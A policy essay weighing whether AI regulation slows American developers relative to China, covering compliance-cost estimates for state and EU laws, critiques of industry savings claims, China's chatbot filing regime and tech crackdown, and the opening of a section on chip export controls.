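Universities developed many of the methods behind today's models, often with public money. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust each number in a neural network, in a 1986 paper written at American universities. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton laid much of the groundwork for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, at the University of Massachusetts. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto showed that a large neural network trained on graphics chips could recognise images better than older methods. Companies then took over much of the work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in most language models, in 2017, and by 2025 Stanford HAI counted only one notable model from academia, against 87 from industry.

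Publicly funded science only partly explains the American lead, because scientists publish their results. Chinese developers can read the transformer paper as easily as American developers can. Canada is the clearest example of a country whose strong research did not produce a leading industry. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal made some of the most important advances in the field, but Canada attracted only $4.3 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and has no developer to match OpenAI. Research helps a country most when the researchers stay nearby, start companies and train students. Z.ai, for example, began as a spin-out from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

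China has nearly caught up with the United States on one measure of research output and passed it on another. American institutions produced 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's total rose from 33 to 41, according to Business Today's report on the AI Index. China now receives 20.6 percent of all citations to AI papers, compared with 12.6 percent for the United States. These figures leave out a growing part of American research, because the leading companies no longer publish many of their methods.

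For the 2026 fiscal year, Trump asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computing and mathematics, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while keeping its AI spending roughly level. Congress refused and approved about $8.75 billion. Keeping AI spending level would not have fully protected the field, because AI companies also hire physicists, mathematicians and statisticians, and the value of research can be hard to foresee. Nobody in 1986 could have known that backpropagation would support a trillion-dollar industry.

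### Which policies would move the lead most

Faster permitting is deregulation in the ordinary sense, since officials would review less or decide sooner. Transmission lines and science budgets require government action. Visa policy involves both. Dropping a $100,000 fee removes a barrier, but the government must also pay enough officers to screen and admit people. None of these policies requires lighter rules for AI models.

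No one can reliably convert these inputs into months of lead, so any ranking of them is a judgment. Over the next two or three years, power and grid connections probably matter most, because the leading companies already have more money than they can quickly turn into working data centres. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft did not blame electricity, and chips or construction could cause the same delay. Permitting reform should help soonest, but it will have a limited effect unless utilities also build the power lines.

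Over five or ten years, immigration may well matter more. The United States can gain researchers whom other countries have paid to educate, and rivals can't hire the ones it admits. Science funding takes even longer to have an effect and benefits everyone who reads the results, but it also pays to train many of the people American companies later hire. More tax breaks for data centres would probably help least, because companies already spend so much.

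A supporter of light regulation could accept this ranking and still oppose new rules on models, because a country short of power and researchers shouldn't take on another handicap. That is a reasonable version of the weak argument, but it also gives officials who fear losing to China a reason to reconsider visa fees and science cuts before state disclosure laws.

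## What AI rules cost American developers

Premise 3 is that new rules would materially slow American developers. A rule can do this in at least six ways. Staff spend time complying with it, and a release may have to wait until they finish. If the rule is vague, lawyers can't be sure what it allows. Conflicting state laws may force a company to build several versions of one product. The threat of fines or lawsuits can make a release seem too risky, and all these burdens may discourage people from starting a company. Most published estimates are about staff time because it is the easiest to measure, but a delayed release could easily cost more.

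### Staff time

In June 2025 New York legislators were debating the RAISE Act, which then included outside audits and five years of record-keeping. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest estimate is less than a year and a half of one person's time. At $395 an hour, a contract rate for software engineers, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million.

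Language models are a weak source for compliance costs, since they have no records of what companies spent. Official estimates are not much better, as Rinehart (2025) points out in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* For a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, the Commerce Department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Business groups called this far too low, while three language models gave 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, once found one official paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Even if the highest estimate for the RAISE Act were too low by a factor of ten, the work would still occupy only about 14 employees, which OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford.

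New York later amended the law to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Rinehart's figures are therefore a rough guide to what SB 53 costs developers, though they are probably too high because SB 53 requires no audits. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 is less useful here because it covers costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

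Estimates for the EU's AI Act range from 0.07 percent of a model's cost to 17 percent of a system's. The low figure comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which priced the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the extra costs were:

- about €644,000 for five more people to evaluate the model, at San Francisco salaries
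- about €410,000 for outside evaluators
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a system of quality checks.

The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost a total of about €1.4 million for a model that costs roughly €2 billion to build. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, it estimated that compliance would take 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and called its estimate preliminary, but it tried to err on the high side, for instance by assuming that developers would fail their first outside evaluation.

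*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two high estimates of what the EU AI Act could cost developers. One is up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system, and the other is up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 percent estimate dates from 2021, before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models. The two estimates agree for a system that costs about €2.4 million, but €400,000 is only 0.02 percent of the cost of a €2 billion model, so it would be a mistake to apply the 17 percent to a frontier developer.

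The European Commission accepts that paperwork is a burden on smaller firms. In November 2025 it proposed simplifying the technical documentation the AI Act requires from them, which it expected to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the savings from its whole package of digital reforms at up to €5 billion by 2029. The AI changes became law in July 2026 and also postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review, so much of the Act's cost can still only be forecast.

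Rules about using AI can cost more in total than rules about making it, because they cover many more companies. Economists working for California estimated that the state's rules on automated decisions would cost businesses $835 million in the first year. They expected each company to need up to 360 hours of programmers' time, or about $33,000. Most of the total would fall on businesses that use software to make decisions about customers and workers, and it would do little to delay developers' next models.

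### Delay, uncertainty and liability

The Future Society's evaluation team would work on a 10^26 model for a little over five months. The Future Society used that figure to calculate salaries and did not forecast any delay. If the team could start only after training ended, and the company had to wait for it to finish, the delay would use up most of a six- or seven-month lead. If the team worked alongside the company's own testers during training, the delay could be close to zero. A rule that adds almost nothing to a company's expenses could therefore still delay it by months.

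Delay is expensive for the company too. Suppose a new model would raise a company's annual revenue of $10 billion by 10 percent. Each month of waiting would then cost about $83 million in sales, many times more than any of the paperwork estimates above.

California's legislators moved away from the kind of rule most likely to cause delay. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it. SB 53 focuses on what happens when a developer releases a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

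Legal uncertainty is harder to quantify. Rinehart objected that under the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a developer could pass its audit and still break the law if a court judged the release unreasonably risky. Colorado lawmakers postponed the state's AI Act until June 2026 and then replaced it, so some of the work done by companies that prepared early was wasted. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, citing "legal uncertainties", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Their reluctance is evidence that company lawyers disliked parts of the code, but not that either company built its models more slowly.

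The fines in frontier laws have become much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. For a model that used $1 billion of compute, the maximum first penalty fell from $100 million to $1 million. A fine of that size is unlikely to stop a large developer from releasing a model, and critics could reasonably doubt that it would deter one from breaking the law. Private lawsuits could cost far more, but people can sue under ordinary law whether or not a state passes a safety act.

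### Products withheld from Europe

The clearest cases of companies withholding or delaying products come from Europe. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama models that handled both images and text in the EU, because it found regulators there unpredictable. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring, a delay it blamed on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

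European customers lost something in these cases. However, the laws involved were mostly about privacy and competition, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The companies still built the products and sold them elsewhere. Losing European users and revenue might slow their later work a little, but the rules did not stop them from making their best models. Apple also had a reason to blame the law, because it was in a wider dispute with the Commission at the time.

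A developer could withhold a model from one American state in the same way, though California would be a costly market to give up. According to Keith, CCIA's Schruers warned on the December panel that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult, and that smaller businesses would bear the heaviest costs. Schruers was making a forecast, and it is much harder to find evidence that a frontier developer has moved, or kept a model out of a state, because of a safety law.

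### What the state bill count shows

The best-known count of state AI legislation in 2025, 1,134 bills and 131 new laws, comes from a tracker run by the National Conference of State Legislatures. CCIA used a version last updated on 10 July, so the count leaves out the year's two main frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law later.

Other researchers counted different things and got very different results. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found 219 AI bills signed into law by September, 62 percent of them in states Trump had won. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, looked only for bills that could affect private companies developing or using AI. They had found 210 by October. Of these, 11 that directly bound industry had become law, and nine more were awaiting a governor's decision. Just 2.9 percent of the bills they classified concerned frontier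 or foundation models. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, found that 26 of the year's new laws directly regulated AI companies.

Hayden also examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025. Eighty-two dealt with deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), and 43 were budget items that often paid for AI research or training. Only 33, passed by 12 states, imposed specific duties on developers or businesses using AI. Hayden wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants states to keep their power to protect children online, so he had a reason to play down the patchwork of state laws. But he published his categories, and the work of Gluck and colleagues supports a similar conclusion.

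The count does show that legislators are very interested in AI and that companies must pay someone to track their bills. The Free State Foundation (2026) reported more than 800 new bills in 44 states and the District of Columbia by March 2026, and *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* cites a tally of over 1,500. Neither number measures the cost of complying, because one strict law in a large state can cost more than a hundred minor ones.

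The cost of a patchwork of state AI laws depends on whether the laws conflict. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that companies operating nationwide end up following the strictest state's law. If so, they pay to comply with one strict law, which may be expensive but does not require 50 versions of a product. Conflicting definitions are a more serious problem. StateScoop's *State chatbot laws could create regulatory patchwork, new report warns* describes how states define chatbots differently in laws meant to protect children, so a company may have to work out state by state whether its product counts as a chatbot.

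Critics of state laws also complain that legislators copy each other. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* warns that the worst ideas spread fastest. Copying does spread bad laws, but it also makes state laws more alike. New York's amendments, for example, left developers with fewer differences to manage between the two main frontier AI laws than the original text would have.

### The $600 billion estimate

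CCIA claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. Trevor Wagener, its chief economist, reaches that figure in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) by adding two amounts:

- **Procurement.** The government will spend about $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants and similar contractors. Wagener assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would raise its use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 3 percent, or $39 billion.
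- **Tax.** He takes an estimate from Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of the extra output, which comes to $561 billion over the decade.

The tax calculation counts everything that AI adds to the economy as a gain from preemption. In Wagener's table, GDP in 2035 is $43,936 billion without preemption and $44,595 billion with it. The 1.5 percent difference is the entire gain that Penn Wharton expected from AI. The calculation would be right only if AI added nothing to American output while state laws remained in force.

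Wagener's own procurement assumption leads to a much smaller number. If preemption raises the use of AI by 20 percent, and the economic gain rises in proportion, then preemption accounts for a sixth of the total gain (0.2 ÷ 1.2). A sixth of $561 billion is about $94 billion, and adding the procurement savings brings the total to $133 billion. This estimate still depends on the 20 percent figure, which Wagener assumes rather than measures.

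Wagener's earlier estimate shows how much the result depends on such choices. CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months before, put the saving at up to $269 billion. Wagener then cut his estimate of the procurement saving from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised that of the tax gain from $204 billion to $561 billion. According to CFO Dive, CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. State laws could well slow the spread of AI somewhat, but the $600 billion figure is not evidence of how much.

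Crenshaw and Richards make a similar projection from Colorado's 2024 law, estimating that applying its requirements nationwide could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030. Their estimate starts from another group's projection that the law would reduce productivity in Colorado by 1 percent. Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check that projection against actual results.

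They also report that a third of small businesses say they would scale down their use of AI under rules like those in Colorado and California. Stated plans are weak evidence of what businesses would do, but some reduction is plausible. Their example of a coffee-shop owner put off by California's privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules is less plausible, because the state's economists counted only 52,326 businesses subject to its privacy law.

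### Thresholds and new companies

A fixed cost is hardest on small companies. If a frontier safety law cost every company it covers a hypothetical $2 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

Thresholds can remove most of that difference. Take SB 53's two tests, 10^26 operations for any duties and $500 million in revenue for the heavier ones, and suppose that the full duties cost $2 million and the lighter ones $200,000. The cost as a share of revenue would then be:

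| Illustrative company | No threshold | Threshold of 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million revenue, uses another company's model | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| $50 million revenue, trains a frontier model | 4% | 4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion revenue, trains a frontier model | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Most AI start-ups build products on someone else's model, so they pay nothing under either threshold. The revenue test matters to the rarer company that has few sales but has raised enough money to train a frontier model. Revenue doesn't show what such a company can afford. If it can raise close to the €2 billion that The Future Society thought a 10^26 model would need, it can also find $2 million for compliance.

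New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, with an exemption for universities doing academic research, according to DLA Piper (2025). A spending test like this covers a well-funded newcomer before it has earned anything, while a revenue test exempts it for a few years. The revenue test is better for competition, but the newcomer's model may be just as dangerous as an established company's.

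A fixed compute threshold will also cover more companies as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A rule that instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to roughly 15 new models a year, and that number should stay fairly stable. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Legislators could therefore raise the threshold before it reached companies far from the frontier.

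A permanent regulator would cost much more than disclosure. A proposed California ballot measure would have created a commission to oversee frontier companies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that it would likely cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees, assessments and penalties on the companies. If ten companies split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million. That is trivial for the largest developers, but a company with $50 million in annual revenue would pay 6 percent of it unless the fees rose with company size.

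### Whether rules protect established companies

Vance's warning that established companies ask for safety rules to keep newcomers out is a version of an old argument about regulatory capture, in which officials end up serving the industry they regulate. There are some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Both companies already publish safety plans and test their models for dangerous abilities, so a law that requires this work changes little for them, but a new rival would have to hire people to do it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said in its defense that it would not require much more of most AI companies than they already did.

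The thresholds weaken this argument, because a start-up below them gains a small cost advantage over OpenAI. Established companies also disagree with each other. CCIA, whose members include several of the richest firms in the industry, has fought state AI laws. Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, Broadband Breakfast reported, and CCIA was not among them. If safety rules reliably shut out competitors, more of these firms would presumably support them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have other motives, such as concern about the risks or a hope that a moderate law now will prevent a stricter one later.

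Regulatory capture becomes a bigger danger when companies need approval for their work. Under a licensing system, or one that relies on a few auditors, large developers could help write standards that suit their own methods. On the December panel, Schruers said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Legislators could require disclosure first and settle these questions before making audits mandatory.

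Supporters of early rules argue that uniform duties can also save developers money. If every large developer must follow its safety plan, none loses business to a rival that drops its own. Incident reports may reveal problems while they are still small, and they give officials facts they can use to write narrower rules. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* traces the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident partly to poorly enforced safety rules. The public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry. The Trump administration's brief interest in licensing after the Mythos previews suggests that a scare could quickly lead to strict rules on AI.

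Early rules could save developers money if they prevented a serious accident that would have led the government to halt releases. Suppose such a halt lasted six months. The $10 billion company that loses $83 million for each month a new model is late would lose about $500 million. Spending $2 million a year on compliance would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a halt by roughly 0.4 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether safety plans and incident reports would achieve it. Japan enforced its nuclear safety rules badly before Fukushima, and incident reports won't prevent accidents if officials in Sacramento or Albany lack the staff to read them and act.

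## How China regulates AI

Chinese officials review chatbots before the public can use them, and American officials don't. Yet Chinese models trail American ones by only about six or seven months, a smaller gap than one would expect if regulation decided which country leads. Either prior approval hinders developers less than supporters of light rules expect, or China applies its rules more lightly than their text suggests.

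China has no single AI law. An official at the state planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the government would speed up work on a comprehensive one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Most current rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The most important, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the mainland public services that generate text, images, audio or video, including services that other companies' software connects to.

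The Measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without the CAC's approval. Because the CAC reviews a model after the company has made it, the review can delay a product without delaying the research behind it.

### One chatbot from training to launch

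Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The process looks roughly like this:

1. The start-up checks its training data. The Measures require lawful sources, respect for intellectual property, and consent or another legal basis for using personal information.
2. It assesses the model against a technical standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which covers the training data, the model and the company's safety measures. The standard also requires a security assessment of the underlying hardware and software.
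3. It makes two filings, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. The algorithm goes to the CAC's central office and the generative AI service to its provincial one.
4. Officials question the chatbot about politics and President Xi Jinping (Davies, 2024, *Communist AI?*). The start-up can't pass by making it refuse everything awkward. A *Financial Times* report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* says that a model should decline no more than 5 percent of the test questions.
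5. Once officials accept the filing, the start-up launches the chatbot. It must display the model's name and filing number prominently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed has an easier route. It only registers the app with local officials, as Sabio explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

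China's filing requirement works more like a licence than a notice to the government. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as saying that regulators withheld acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process told ChinaTalk in 2024 that its procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. This makes it hard for developers to plan a launch date, which is one of the problems that American companies fear from licensing.

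The CAC had nevertheless accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026, plus 955 registered apps and functions, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). It accepted 446 services in 2025, or about 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace was higher in September and October 2026, when the CAC accepted 133, or about 66 a month. These totals count only approvals, so they don't show how long applicants waited or how many gave up.

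Apple received approval to offer Apple Intelligence on Chinese iPhones in July 2026 and registered it for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). Chinese users were due to get it in December, more than two years after Americans. But Apple also trained a model specially for China with Alibaba's support, which must have taken time, and a foreign company's wait is a poor guide to how long a Chinese company like DeepSeek waits.

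### Duties after launch

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a marker in the file's metadata. When a chatbot produces illegal content, the provider must stop and remove it, correct the model through retraining or other means, and report to officials. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, most network operators have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. That deadline is much shorter than those in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but it covers a different and much broader range of incidents.

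The newest rules cover chatbots that simulate a friend, partner or relative. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and forbid providers from encouraging emotional dependence or offering virtual partners to minors (Roeingh, *Love, Simulated*, 2026). The chatbot must give a reminder to anyone who uses it for more than two hours without a break. Providers need a security assessment when they launch such a service, make major technical changes, and reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

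The largest companies responded by removing the features. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service two weeks before the rules took effect, and Alibaba's Qianwen did so the day they took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, with roughly 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, less than $30,000, which can hardly explain the closures. Officials can also suspend a service, which is a much bigger threat to companies this large.

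Penalties elsewhere in Chinese law are heavier. Since January 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed*. This is slightly more than the maximum fine per violation under California's SB 53. Chinese courts can also imprison developers. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that two people in Shanghai were sentenced to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for building an app that produced obscene content. They have appealed.

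### State support and the crowd of developers

The Chinese government reviews chatbots and also funds much of the AI industry. Caixin reports that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, or more than $8 billion, has begun investing. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 directs ministries and local governments to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. It sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. A developer that passes the CAC's review can therefore expect officials to help it find customers.

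Cities add their own programmes. In July 2026 Beijing adopted measures to promote AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. AI companies in the city raised over 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year, over 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

Research on state venture capital is mixed. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that government funds kept investing when the trade war with the United States made private funds pull back from exposed industries, and that their presence promoted innovation by start-ups. But ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, which covers 280 cities over 20 years, found that such funds increased early-stage investment while apparently reducing the number of new companies overall. Money poured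 into the industries officials favoured, and other industries lost out. AI is one of the favoured industries, so both findings are consistent with state money helping AI in particular.

Regulation can also protect Chinese developers. The Measures allow officials to block foreign services that don't comply, and few American companies would agree to train a chatbot to uphold the Communist Party's "core socialist values". Chinese developers therefore face less competition at home from the strongest American models.

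China has many competing AI developers, which had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). Most of these models are far from the frontier, and minor variations can inflate such a count. The variety of developers is more impressive. Gul points out that capable models come from the university spin-out Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, as well as from internet giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance. If officials punish one of these companies, or it makes a bad bet, several others can carry on.

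Officials have also tolerated open-weight release, although the Interim Measures don't mention it. Users abroad can therefore run a Chinese model without the filters that its maker applies at home. This tolerance may now be narrowing. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of a model that meets any of three tests set out in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

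- its training used at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten best on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the compute test, since the largest used about a fifth of the required compute. But Kimi K3 and three others exceed the parameter limit, and the ranking test could cover many more.

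The proposal exempts technology that is already public. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as promising "automatic licensing" for open-source work, so companies could export it once they had registered the exports. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether this will be extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. Officials had not adopted the list by 20 November, but exporters already had to register covered transfers, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

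### What the 2020–2022 crackdown did to start-ups

The crackdown on technology companies is a harsher test of Chinese regulation than the AI rules are. As part of it, new antitrust guidelines for online platforms took effect on 7 February 2021. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, uses data from 2020 to 2022 to compare 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent and other giants had been heavily involved with 127 in which they had not. Relative to the other industries, those with heavy involvement had 22.66 percent fewer investments a month and 17.37 percent fewer new companies.

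This result is surprising because antitrust rules are supposed to make room for newcomers. The researchers attribute it to uncertainty. Investors could no longer tell which business models officials would accept, and they cut early-stage funding the most. New founders also avoided businesses that resembled the giants'.

The figures probably overstate the economy-wide loss, because some of the money moved to other Chinese industries. SCMP's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown* describes investors turning from internet businesses to semiconductors, robotics and business software in 2021. If money left an exposed industry for one in the comparison group, the study counts it twice, as a fall in one and a rise in the other. The move may even have helped AI, which depends more on chips and engineers than on shopping apps. But The Japan Times (2022) reported that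 investors crowded into the few sectors they still considered safe, paying inflated prices for start-ups that had little more than a slide presentation.

The boom in venture funding for Chinese startups ended in 2022, when funding fell by 46.4 percent to $57.4 billion and the number of deals fell by 14.4 percent, according to GlobalData's *Venture capital investment in China startups nosedives 46.4% in 2022* (2023). The average deal therefore shrank from about $24 million to $15 million. GlobalData blamed both the crackdown and the strict zero-COVID policy, but we can't tell from a national total how much of the decline each caused.

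Officials wound down the crackdown in 2023, but this did not quickly restore investors' confidence. Fortune (2024) reported that funds raising money in yuan had collected only $5.38 billion by that September, compared with a peak of nearly $125 billion in 2017. The crackdown began three years after that peak, so other causes must explain much of the decline.

AI recovered much better than the rest of the start-up economy. DeepSeek and Moonshot both began in 2023, and founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Lighter enforcement does not account for all of this, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the campaign ended, set off a boom in AI investment in many countries.

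### Two readings of the Chinese record

Critics of the strong version of the case for light regulation can point to China as a counterexample. Its developers came within months of the frontier even though officials checked their chatbots before release, so prior approval does not decide who leads. The content rules do constrain what chatbots say. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots all kept to Beijing's official positions when researchers questioned them in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York.

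Supporters of light regulation can answer that without these rules, China might have caught up entirely. But Chinese developers are also short of chips and money, and nobody has shown how much of the lag, if any, is due to the review process. A better objection is that the CAC mainly checks what a chatbot says. Training a model to avoid forbidden political topics may be much easier than proving that it can never help someone build a weapon, so China's experience is weak evidence of how much a licence requiring such proof would burden developers.

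In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), Angela Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that Chinese AI laws give the public little protection. In her view, Beijing mainly uses them to tell companies and local officials what it wants and to coordinate their work, which helps the industry grow. Zhang (2023) had predicted that regulation would help Chinese AI companies in the short term, but that shielding large firms from accountability could eventually stifle innovation. On her account, China is lenient in holding AI companies accountable, so its progress is not evidence that strict rules are harmless.

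She also describes a cycle in which officials leave a new industry alone while it grows, turn suddenly strict, and then relax again (summarised in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*). Alibaba and Tencent went through this cycle. If AI follows the same course, the current leniency could end abruptly. The study by Rong and colleagues suggests that start-ups would suffer most.

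Events since she wrote support only part of her view. The companies that withdrew companion features in the summer of 2026 included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are among China's most favoured companies. *China TMT*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, also found that AI enforcement intensified significantly in late 2025. Leniency seems to depend more on the subject than on the company. Officials are strict about politics, and lately about emotional dependence, but they barely regulate the training of more capable models. Draft ethics rules published by the industry ministry and other agencies in August 2025 would change this slightly by requiring outside experts to review some research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems.

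If this is right, China is a weak precedent for licensing frontier models in the United States, because Chinese officials don't license their development. It is a better precedent for lighter duties, since Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier while having to file with regulators, pass tests, label their output and keep to a political line. American companies have far more money, so they should be able to publish a safety plan. China's record also qualifies premise 4, because its officials will shut down popular AI products when they see a threat to social order but haven't shown they would hold back frontier research.

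The CAC could do most to settle the disagreement by publishing each company's application and approval dates. If DeepSeek and Alibaba waited a week while unknown companies with similar products waited six months, Zhang would be right about favouritism. If everyone waited for months, prior approval would be a real burden that Chinese developers had coped with. Data on refusals and withdrawn applications would also help. So would the dates on which companies finished their models, since a long review matters less if the developer is already training the next one.

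China's proposed export controls could provide a cleaner test of whether AI developers can cope with prior approval. If Beijing adopts them, a model with slightly more than two trillion parameters will need a licence that a slightly smaller one may not. If Moonshot and Alibaba got their licences quickly and automatically, that would suggest the rule is mostly a formality for favoured firms. If their licences took months and their models still kept pace with the smaller ones, that would be much stronger evidence that developers can cope. But developers could undermine the comparison by keeping their models just under the limit.

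## Chip export controls and distillation

Restrictions may be the American policies that hold Chinese developers back most. The government has required licences for sales of the best chips to China since 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic now try to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. A purely permissive policy would let American companies sell chips, computing power and access to their models to any customer. Chip controls and copying both matter for premise 4, because an American delay would also slow Chinese developers if they learn from American models, and officials in Washington can protect the lead without speeding up American developers if Chinese developers need American chips.

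### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The Commerce Department issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They limited China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that its Bureau of Industry and Security called "critical for military advantage". Exporters needed a licence to sell China a computing chip that was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on one of these versions.

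In October 2023 the BIS replaced its link-speed test with a test of performance density, or processing power relative to chip area. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries because buyers had been routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

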